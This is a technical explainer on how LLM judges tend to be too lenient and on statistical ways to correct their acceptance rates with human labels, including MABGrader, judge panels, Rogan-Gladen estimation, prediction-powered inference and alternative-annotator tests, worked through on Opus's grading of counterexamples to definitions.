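Asking the same judge many times averages out random variation, but not a constant tendency to score too high. Ospanov and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were on average 1.35 points too high after one attempt and 1.38 points too high when the researchers took the most common grade from 16 attempts. All 16 attempts gave the same grade on 38 of the 48 solutions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

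Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, has the model write a defence of each grade from 0 to 7, including grades it would not normally give. The model then rates how well each defence holds up against the proof. An algorithm selects which defences to check again and picks the grade with the best average rating.

| Judge | Average error, most common of 16 grades | Average error, MABGrader | Weighted kappa, most common of 16 | Weighted kappa, MABGrader |
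|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The method brought Kimi and Gemini much closer to the experts' overall level of strictness, but made Qwen too strict. Gemini's correlation with the experts also rose from 0.52 to 0.63, so the method did more than shift Gemini's threshold.

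Breaking ties in favour of the lower grade helped in at least one case. Experts gave a proof with an indexing error 5. Gemini gave it 7 in all 16 ordinary attempts, and in one of them dismissed the error as a typo. With MABGrader, the defences of 7 and 5 both received the top rating, so the rule chose 5. But Ospanov and colleagues did not test this rule separately, and in their formal description the algorithm breaks ties at random. Most of the improvement probably comes from defending every grade, since Qwen's weighted kappa was already 0.56 with a fixed number of checks per defence instead of the algorithm.

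A judge could write the best case that a counterexample is valid and the best case that it is invalid, then compare them. Under a strict tie rule, it would reject the counterexample if neither case was clearly better. This rule would only raise the threshold for acceptance, but writing both cases might reveal a clause the judge had overlooked.

### Fourteen judges and a veto

Jain and colleagues tried combining the verdicts of 14 models that judged feedback on student programs. Most were from 2024 or 2025, and they included Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Individually, most had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

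Majority voting barely helped, with a specificity of only 19.2%, because most of the judges were lenient. Jain and colleagues then rejected feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid. This minority veto raised specificity to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%.

These rates imply a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge on the panel, had a similar d′ of about 1.1 but a c of about −0.4. So even with the veto, the panel was only about as good as Gemini at telling good feedback from bad, and it was much more lenient. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted the same 26% or so of it.

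Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They had human labels for feedback from six models and compared methods by their largest error.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
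| Regression on human labels | 1.2 |

The regression estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake and uses this to correct the acceptance rates, without changing the verdict on any item. Its largest error was 15.8 points without human labels, but labels for one model's feedback were enough for it to match the best voting rule. The figure of 1.2 is an average over six tests, each using five labelled sets and testing on the sixth. This is an easier test than keeping the error low for all six models at once, as the veto did.

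The veto also needs human labels, because without them researchers cannot know whether four votes is the right number. A panel of newer models, or one grading counterexamples, might need a different number. Jain and colleagues leave to future work the tasks on which human judges disagree.

### Judges from other model families

Judging with another company's model would remove any preference Opus has for its own counterexamples. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average but o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. However, o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low, so a judge from the same family is not always more lenient.

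A panel of models from several families also lets the user choose a threshold. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three open-weight models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs with a correct solution available. Human graders passed 34% of the proofs. The figures below are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Passed | Passed, of proofs the humans failed | Failed, of proofs the humans passed | d′ | c |
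|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 28% | 5% | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 18% | 11% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% | 10% | 19% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Majority of the three | 42% | 16% | 9% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| All three must pass | 31% | 7% | 22% | 2.3 | +0.4 |

Compared with a majority vote, requiring all three judges to pass a proof more than halved the share of bad proofs that passed and more than doubled the share of good proofs that failed. The panel distinguished good proofs from bad about equally well under both rules, so requiring unanimity mainly made it stricter. Grayzel had expected the majority vote to be the safest choice, but it did no better than DeepSeek alone.

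A panel can also rotate its members, so that each judge grades an equal share of the items. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cancels the average differences in leniency between judges while requiring only one verdict per item. The differences can be large. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers to a set of chatbot questions an average of 8.0 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 6.0. But rotation only recovers the panel's average, which will be too lenient if every judge is. Shared leniency may become a bigger problem, since Goel and colleagues (2025, cited in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

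### Choosing a cut-off from human labels

Researchers can ask the judge for a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, then choose the minimum score that counts as acceptance. In a hypothetical example, a judge scores 100 counterexamples from 1 to 6, and human raters accept 30 of them. Researchers could then set the minimum so that the judge also accepts about 30.

| Lowest score accepted | Accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with humans |
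|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 87% | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 29 | 70% | 89% | 83% |
| 6 | 14 | 40% | 97% | 80% |

A cut-off of 5 gives the highest agreement and nearly matches the human acceptance rate. It still gets 17 items wrong, accepting 8 that the humans rejected and rejecting 9 that they accepted. Moving the cut-off cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the scores.

A cut-off works only if better and worse items get different scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs without a reference solution, it almost never gave less than 3 out of 7. Mahdavi and colleagues found that no simple cut-off on these scores reliably separated proofs with no progress from those with some. With their best multi-step methods, a cut-off could separate them with high accuracy. Training a judge on expert ratings can also improve its scores, as it did for critiques of philosophical positions.

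*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that model judges' scores also depend on the rating scale and can vary materially between runs of the same prompt. Researchers should therefore settle the instructions and the scale before they choose a cut-off, then check the cut-off on human labels they did not use to choose it. The sixty counterexamples would give only a rough cut-off, because the human majority accepted just 17 of them, and rejecting one more of those 17 would lower sensitivity by about 6 percentage points.

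### Calibrating a judge's confidence

A cut-off treats all items alike, but a judge may be too lenient only with some kinds, such as long texts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that can correct different kinds of item differently. The judge gives each verdict a confidence score, and CaLLM uses human labels to adjust it. If the adjustment works, human raters agree with about 70% of the verdicts that have an adjusted confidence of 70%, both overall and within each group, such as cases where one answer is much longer than the other. CaLLM searches for these groups in a numerical representation of the texts, so researchers don't have to name them all in advance.

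In tests on five collections of paired answers, the judge had to predict which answer people preferred. CaLLM reduced the typical miscalibration linked to answer order by 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%, and it raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. The gains were largest on the big collections. On one with 73,900 pairs, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but on the smallest, with 709 pairs, CaLLM only matched the best alternative method. Telling CaLLM whether the first or second answer was longer reduced the remaining length-related error by about a third.

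CaLLM corrects each group separately, so it can change the order of items as well as the threshold, which could improve discernment. For counterexamples, useful groups might be long definitions, cases that Opus wrote itself, and cases meant to show that a definition is too narrow. But the researchers tested only pairs and left scores for single items to future work. Sixty labelled counterexamples would also be far too few to estimate a separate correction for each group.

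### A grading procedure for counterexamples

The following procedure adapts some of these methods to counterexamples. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on this task.

1. **Fix the reading of the definition.** Before any grading, a person writes down how to read each ambiguous term, for example that "building" includes part of a building. The model and the human raters receive the same note.
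2. **Withhold the author's explanation.** The judge sees the facts of the case, but no argument that the definition fails.
3. **Ask whether the definition already handles the case.** The judge first says whether the case meets the definition's conditions, quoting the clause that decides it. It then says whether the case is an example of the concept. If both answers are yes or both are no, the definition handles the case, and the verdict is "invalid".
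4. **Ask for a score.** If the answers differ, the judge writes the best argument for and against the counterexample and scores it from 1 (almost certainly fails) to 6 (almost certainly succeeds). If two scores seem equally good, it gives the lower one. If the judge cannot answer one of the questions in step 3, it gives a 1 and marks the case as unclear.
5. **Apply the cut-off.** Researchers choose the lowest acceptable score from a set of human-graded counterexamples and use it for all the others.

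Here is how step 3 would treat four invented cases for "A library is a building that stores books", where "building" includes part of a building.

| Case | Meets the definition? | Is it a library? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher's warehouse | Yes | No | Goes on to a score |
| A town library that also lends power tools | Yes | Yes | Invalid: handled |
| A library on the second floor of the town hall | Yes | Yes | Invalid: handled |
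| A van that lends books to villagers | No | Yes | Goes on to a score |

The first three steps are meant to improve discernment. The written reading serves partly as a marking scheme, and the judge has to check the definition before it can credit an interesting case. Stopping at "handled" also prevents the mistake Kimi made with the flawed proof, when it gave points for later steps although the first had failed. Withholding the explanation could change the threshold instead, since plausible explanations made the judges in Cai and colleagues' study more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The tie rule and the cut-off affect only the threshold.

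The procedure would not resolve disagreements about the concept itself, such as whether make-believe without rules is a game. If most disputed items involve such disagreements, the first three steps would change few verdicts, and only the cut-off would bring the model's acceptance rate closer to that of humans.

Researchers could first run the procedure on the sixty counterexamples, where Opus accepted all 17 items that the human majority accepted and 19 that the majority rejected. A successful procedure would reject many of the 19 and keep nearly all of the 17. For a fair test, researchers would then need new items, and they would add the steps one at a time to see which helped.

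### Signs of over-correction

A judge that has been made too strict rejects good counterexamples as well as bad ones. Its acceptance rate might fall to the human average of 32% even though it accepts different counterexamples than people do. Researchers should check its sensitivity, the share of human-accepted counterexamples it accepts, as well as its acceptance rate. They could include counterexamples that nearly everyone accepts, such as the joyless poker player or the stopped clock, and treat any rejection of these as a sign that the judge may be too strict.

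The judge's explanations can also show that it has become too strict. It might stretch a definition to cover a case that actually refutes it, for instance by classifying a library van as a building. It might also dismiss real but unusual cases as unrealistic, though a strange case can still refute a definition that allows no exceptions.

Over-correction would also distort the results of Drucker and Mahowald's procedure, in which models repeatedly repair a definition. If the judge rejects too many good counterexamples, the acceptance rate will fall towards zero too early, and a definition that still has clear exceptions will look finished.

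## Correcting a model's acceptance rate with human labels

Opus graded 3,000 counterexamples for Drucker and Mahowald, and people graded only sixty. To estimate the share of these counterexamples that people would accept, researchers can have people grade a sample, measure how the judge's verdicts differ from theirs, and adjust the judge's overall acceptance rate. They don't have to make the judge stricter, and the adjustment doesn't change any individual verdict. The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so a "good" counterexample below is one that the human standard accepts.

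### Working back from the observed rate

A judge accepts some good counterexamples rightly and some bad ones wrongly. Let T be the true share of good counterexamples, H the judge's hit rate (its sensitivity) and F its false-alarm rate (1 minus its specificity). The judge's acceptance rate A is then:

A = H × T + F × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives:

T = (A − F) / (H − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. In the invented table of 100 counterexamples near the start, H was 83.3% and F was 35.7%. If the same judge accepted 45% of a new batch, the corrected acceptance rate would be (0.45 − 0.357) / (0.833 − 0.357), or about 20%.

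The estimator assumes that H and F are the same in the new batch as in the calibration set, the items that both people and the judge have graded. It does not require the share of good items to be the same. Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation where half of the new items were good. The estimate stayed accurate as the share of good calibration items varied from 25% to 75%, while the other estimators they compared became biased.

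The denominator, H − F, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad items equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in A and F. With a J of 0.5, for example, an error of 5 percentage points in A becomes an error of 10 percentage points in T.

### Subtracting the average difference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's acceptance rate and subtracts D, the judge's rate minus the human rate on the calibration set:

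T = A − D

In the invented table the judge accepted 50% and the humans 30%, so D is 20 points. For the new batch the estimate is 45 − 20, or 25%.

The two methods give 25% and 20% because they assume different things. Prediction-powered inference assumes that D is the same in the new batch. But D depends on the items as well as the judge, since a permissive judge wrongly accepts more items when more of them are bad. If H and F stayed the same while the share of good items fell from 30% to 20%, D would grow from 20 points to about 25.

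A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight w:

T = human rate on the calibration set + w × (judge's rate on the new items − judge's rate on the calibration set)

A weight of 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. Researchers choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a weight of 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator. All three methods therefore start from the human rate on the calibration set and differ in how much they adjust it using the judge's verdicts.

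### How precise the estimates are

Suppose the judge grades n new items, and the calibration set has m items, of which people accepted m₁ and rejected m₀. The variances of the two basic estimates are approximately:

Rogan-Gladen: [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − T)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + T² H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

Prediction-powered: A(1 − A)/n + V/m

Here V is the variance, across items, of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human verdict. That difference is 1 when only the judge accepts, −1 when only the humans do, and 0 when they agree. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the estimate's variance. More model verdicts shrink only the terms divided by n, and the rest of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

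In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with a random calibration set and large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the tuned version is at least as precise as either. They also compared the methods on real votes between answers by Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a tenth of each set (between 41 and 49 votes). The 90% intervals for the share of votes that Claude won were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which covers most of the possible range.

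Having people grade a random sample is often better than using a judge. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

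In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than direct human grading in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often.

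### Acceptance rates in the long chains

The rates that most need correcting come from Drucker and Mahowald's full chains, which Opus graded with no human verdicts beyond the sixty.

| Step in the chain | Accepted, Opus's own chains | Accepted, mixed-model chains |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 48% |
| Second and third | 42% to 50% | |
| Sixth to tenth | 17% to 30% | |
| Fiftieth | | 9% |
| All graded steps | 36% | 21% |

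As the definitions in the mixed chains grew longer, many turned into lists of special cases. Showing the models the earlier rounds did not help. Opus accepted 35% of the counterexamples in its own chains with that history and 36% without it.

The rates also differed by concept. In Opus's own chains, each concept had sixty counterexamples from six separate chains.

| Most often accepted | Rate | Least often accepted | Rate |
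|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 55% | Mistake | 12% |
| Forgive | 52% | Cheat | 15% |
| Weed | 48% | Decide | 22% |
| Friend | 47% | Expert | 23% |

Concepts with a high rate in one chain tended to have a high rate in the others. Drucker and Mahowald offer several explanations. Some concepts may really be harder to define, and models may have picked up good definitions of much-discussed concepts from their training data. Definitions of some concepts also keep shifting. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, came and went about four times per chain.

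### Correcting the 36%

The calibration set here is the sixty counterexamples, with the human majority as the standard. Opus accepted all 17 that the majority accepted and 19 of the 43 that it rejected, so H is 100% and F is 44.2%. Its acceptance rate was 60%. Rogan-Gladen then gives:

T = (0.60 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) = 28%

The result is 17 out of 60 again because the correction must return the human rate on the items used to calibrate it. The match therefore checks the arithmetic but is not evidence that the method works on other items.

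Opus accepted 36% of all 1,200 counterexamples in its own chains. For these, Rogan-Gladen gives:

T = (0.36 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) = −15%

A share can't be negative. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the difference on the sixty items (19 out of 60, or 31.7 points) from 36%, which leaves about 4%. This estimate looks more sensible but is no more trustworthy, because the same subtraction gives negative estimates, from −15% to −2%, for the sixth to tenth steps.

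Both methods fail because Opus's error rates on the sixty items, which came from early in the chains, do not apply to late items. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 44% accepts at least 44% of any batch, even if every item in it is bad. Opus accepted only 17% to 30% at the late steps, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 30%, and at some steps at most 17%.

Chance could explain part of the mismatch. With only 43 rejected items, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 30% to 59%, and the −15% estimate has a margin of error of about 31 points. But even a false-alarm rate of about 30% is too high for the steps where Opus accepted 17%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 100%. Doing so here would hide the impossible values but wouldn't make the calibration set more suitable.

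The next table applies the common formula to the 1,200 counterexamples. Its last column shows how many human-graded items each method would need for a margin of 5 points, assuming those items are drawn at random from the ones being reported and Opus has the same error rates on them as on the sixty. All figures are calculated from Drucker and Mahowald's results.

| Method | Weight on Opus | Estimate from the sixty items | Items needed for a 5-point margin |
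|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 0 | 28% | 310 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.47 | 17% | 230 |
| Prediction-powered | 1 | 4% | 330 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.79 | −15% | 870 |

The estimates differ by 43 points because Opus accepted 60% of the calibration items but only 36% of the whole set, and each method multiplies that gap by a different weight. If the calibration items were a random sample of the 1,200, Opus's acceptance rate on them would be close to 36%, and all four methods would give almost the same estimate. The source of the calibration items therefore matters much more than the choice of estimator.

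### How many items people would have to grade

The figure of 330 for prediction-powered inference follows from the variance formula. On the sixty items, the difference between Opus and the majority was 1 for 19 items and 0 for the other 41, so V is 0.317 × 0.683, or 0.216. Since Opus has already graded every item of interest, only the second term matters:

1.96 × √(0.216 / m) = 0.05, so m = 1.96² × 0.216 / 0.05² ≈ 330

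With m = 60 human labels, the margin would be 12 points. If researchers care only about these 1,200 counterexamples, about 260 labels would be enough, because people would have graded over a fifth of the set. To generalise to other counterexamples that Opus might write, they would need about 470 labels.

The table shows that plain prediction-powered inference would need slightly more human labels than grading a random sample by hand and ignoring Opus. Only the tuned version would need fewer labels, by about a quarter. Opus might make fewer errors on late items, which would increase the saving, but people would have to grade some of those items to find out.

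The sample should cover all parts of the chains. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and compared two ways of dividing 200 human labels among the groups. Labeling the same number of answers in every group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, while labeling in proportion to each group's size gave 2.5. The ten steps in Opus's chains have equal numbers of counterexamples, so researchers could take 33 from each. This would be enough to estimate the overall rate but not the rates for single steps, where the margin of error would be about 16 points, or for single concepts, where it would be about 22.

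With more labels, researchers could estimate the judge's errors separately for each group. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for groups that differ in features such as length, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets a judge's error rates vary across outputs.

### Which findings survive a permissive judge

Opus's absolute acceptance rates are not reliable estimates of how often people would accept the counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald say the rates are probably best read as upper bounds on human acceptance rates. This is right as long as Opus wrongly accepts more counterexamples than it wrongly rejects, as it did on the sixty counterexamples.

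Trends and rankings are safer. If H and F stay the same, the observed rate rises and falls with the true one, so a permissive judge still puts steps and concepts in the right order. It understates the differences between them, because a true difference of 10 points shows up as only 10 × J points. But F did not stay the same in the late steps, so each comparison needs its own check that H and F are stable.

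The decline in Opus's own chains passes a fairly demanding test. Opus accepted 69% of the first counterexamples. If its false-alarm rate on them was no higher than the 44% on the sixty items, at least 44% of them were good, since (0.69 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) is 0.44. At the late steps, Opus accepted 30% at most, so no more than about 36% were good, even if Opus missed one good counterexample in six. The share of good counterexamples therefore fell, though perhaps by much less than the acceptance rate.

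The mixed chains fail the same check. A false-alarm rate of 44% at the first step would mean that only 7% of the counterexamples there were good, so the fall in acceptance from 48% to 9% could in principle come entirely from Opus making fewer false alarms at later steps. The sixty items are also weak evidence about these chains, because different models wrote the items and the chains. A partial check would take little work, since the five raters have already graded twenty items from each of three steps, but Drucker and Mahowald publish only the combined human rate.

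Only the largest differences between concepts are reliable. With a false-alarm rate of up to 44%, at least 19% of the counterexamples for "neighbor" were good, compared with roughly 12% at most for "mistake". The minimum for "friend" is 5%, so the order of "friend" and "mistake" could be reversed. Agreement between separate chains does not settle the order, because if Opus applies "friend" unusually broadly, it will do so in all six chains and the rate will be consistently too high.

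Fiedler shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when researchers assume that a judge has the same error rates for every model. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A similar error could affect a comparison between Opus's counterexamples and those of other models.

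The mixed chains' definitions grew from 11 words to 95, and this result needs no correction because it is a word count. The finding that their accuracy stopped improving is less secure, because it relies on Opus's ratings of the definitions, and people graded only counterexamples.

### Wrongly accepted counterexamples in a repair loop

In Drucker and Mahowald's chains, a model repairs the definition after every counterexample, good or bad, and Opus grades the counterexamples only afterwards. Opus's permissiveness therefore did not affect the chains, but many of the repairs may have addressed what the paper calls "phantom problems".

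Such a repair can make the definition worse. For example, the definition "A library is a building that stores books for people to borrow" already covers a town library that also lends power tools, so that library fails as a counterexample. A model that tries to fix the definition anyway might write "a building that stores books or tools for people to borrow". This wrongly includes a factory storeroom where workers borrow drills, which the original definition excluded. The storeroom can then serve as a valid counterexample in the next round, so a needless repair can also keep the acceptance rate up in later rounds.

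Letting Opus decide which of the sixty counterexamples deserved a repair would have removed 24 bad ones and no good ones. The human majority rejected 19 of the 36 that Opus would have let through, so more than half of the remaining repairs would still have been unnecessary by the majority's standard.

The filter works less well as good counterexamples become rarer. Suppose 10% of the counterexamples late in a chain are good, and the judge accepts all of these and 20% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 counterexamples, it accepts 10 good and 18 bad, so nearly two in three repairs are needless, even though this judge accepts a far smaller share of bad counterexamples than Opus did on the sixty. The loop also needs a stopping rule. If it stops only when the judge finds no more valid counterexamples, it may never stop with a permissive judge, and the definition will keep growing.

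### When the human raters disagree

The corrections so far use the majority's verdict, but the five raters often disagreed. Prediction-powered inference can use any number as the human verdict, including the share of raters who accepted an item. The average rater accepted 32% of the sixty items, 28 points less than Opus, so using that share raises the estimate for the 1,200 from 4% to 8%. Using only the most lenient rater's verdicts gives 18%, and using only the strictest rater's gives −4%. The sixty items are still the wrong calibration set, but this spread shows how much the estimate depends on who does the grading. Reducing the spread would require more raters or a clearer standard, not a larger sample of counterexamples.

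Some disagreement between raters comes from making them choose one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* considers raters who find two answers reasonable but may give only one. Two such raters can see an item the same way and still pick different answers, and no one can recover their actual views from these forced choices. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small agreed best with people when raters could mark every reasonable answer. Judged by forced choices, it ranked seventh of eight and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small.

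Different ways of deciding open cases could produce a gap like the one between Opus and the human raters. Suppose the model and the human raters agree that, of 100 counterexamples, 20 are clearly valid, 50 are clearly invalid and 30 are open to either verdict. If the humans reject the open cases when they have to choose and the model accepts them, the humans will accept 20% and the model 50%, although they agree about which cases are open.

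Researchers can test for this by giving both the people and the model a third option, "either verdict is reasonable". They would then report a range for the share of valid counterexamples. In the invented case, it is 20% to 50%, depending on whether the open ones count as valid. Someone repairing definitions might count only the clearly valid cases, while someone looking for anything worth discussing might include the open ones too.

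### Tests for replacing a human rater

A researcher may instead want to know whether a model could replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares, item by item, how well the model and that rater agree with the others. The model passes if, with a small allowance for being cheaper, it does significantly better than at least half of the raters.

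The full test needs every rater's verdict on every item, but Drucker and Mahowald's published agreement rates give a first impression.

| Rater left out | Rater's average agreement with the other four | Opus's average agreement with the same four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% |
| 4 | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 70% | 62% |

In all five cases, Opus agreed with the remaining panel less often than the person left out did, though mostly by a few points. Whether Opus passed would depend on the size of the allowance.

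*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that does not require the same people to grade every item. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares disagreement in the mixed and all-human panels. The model passes if disagreement is reliably no more than 10% higher in the mixed panels. About 100 items are usually enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. No model passed on a dataset about persuasiveness.

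Omar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but allows more than two raters. They advise against the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass it when people barely agree. The pairwise figures for the sixty counterexamples imply an alpha of about 0.26 for panels of three people, just above that limit. With Opus in place of one person, alpha would be about 0.29.

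Opus might therefore pass this test, although sixty items may be too few to show it. But the panel's average acceptance rate would rise from 32% to 41%. Alpha goes up because the mixed panel's verdicts split more evenly between acceptance and rejection, so chance alone would produce more disagreement. Passing shows that a model preserves much of what the raters have in common, but not that its acceptance rate can be reported without correction.

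A model can also pass by matching only the larger group of raters. In a simulation with two groups who held different views, such a model often passed, while one that matched the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. If philosophers divide into schools over a concept, researchers could run the test separately for each school, as Omar and colleagues suggest for groups with different perspectives.

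### What a report should state

Fiedler lists what a study with a model judge should report, including the type of correction, the calibration design and the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. For counterexamples, the essential points are:

- the judge's uncorrected acceptance rate, and whether the main result is that rate or a corrected one
- who the human raters were, how often they agreed, and how the study combined their verdicts
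- how many items people graded, and whether these came at random from the items being reported
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on those items
- which estimator the study used, and what its margin of error covers
- for comparisons between steps, concepts or authors, whether the judge's errors differ between them
- how many items the raters considered open to either verdict

If the judge's J is low or its errors differ between the groups, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

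With invented results, a report on the 1,200 counterexamples might read: "Opus accepted 432 of 1,200 counterexamples (36%). Five philosophers graded a random 330 of these, 33 from each step. Opus accepted 119 of the 330, and a majority of the philosophers accepted 66. Opus's sensitivity was 89% and specificity 77%. Prediction-powered inference gives a corrected acceptance rate of 20%, plus or minus 4 points of sampling error. The philosophers considered 40 of the 330 open to either verdict."
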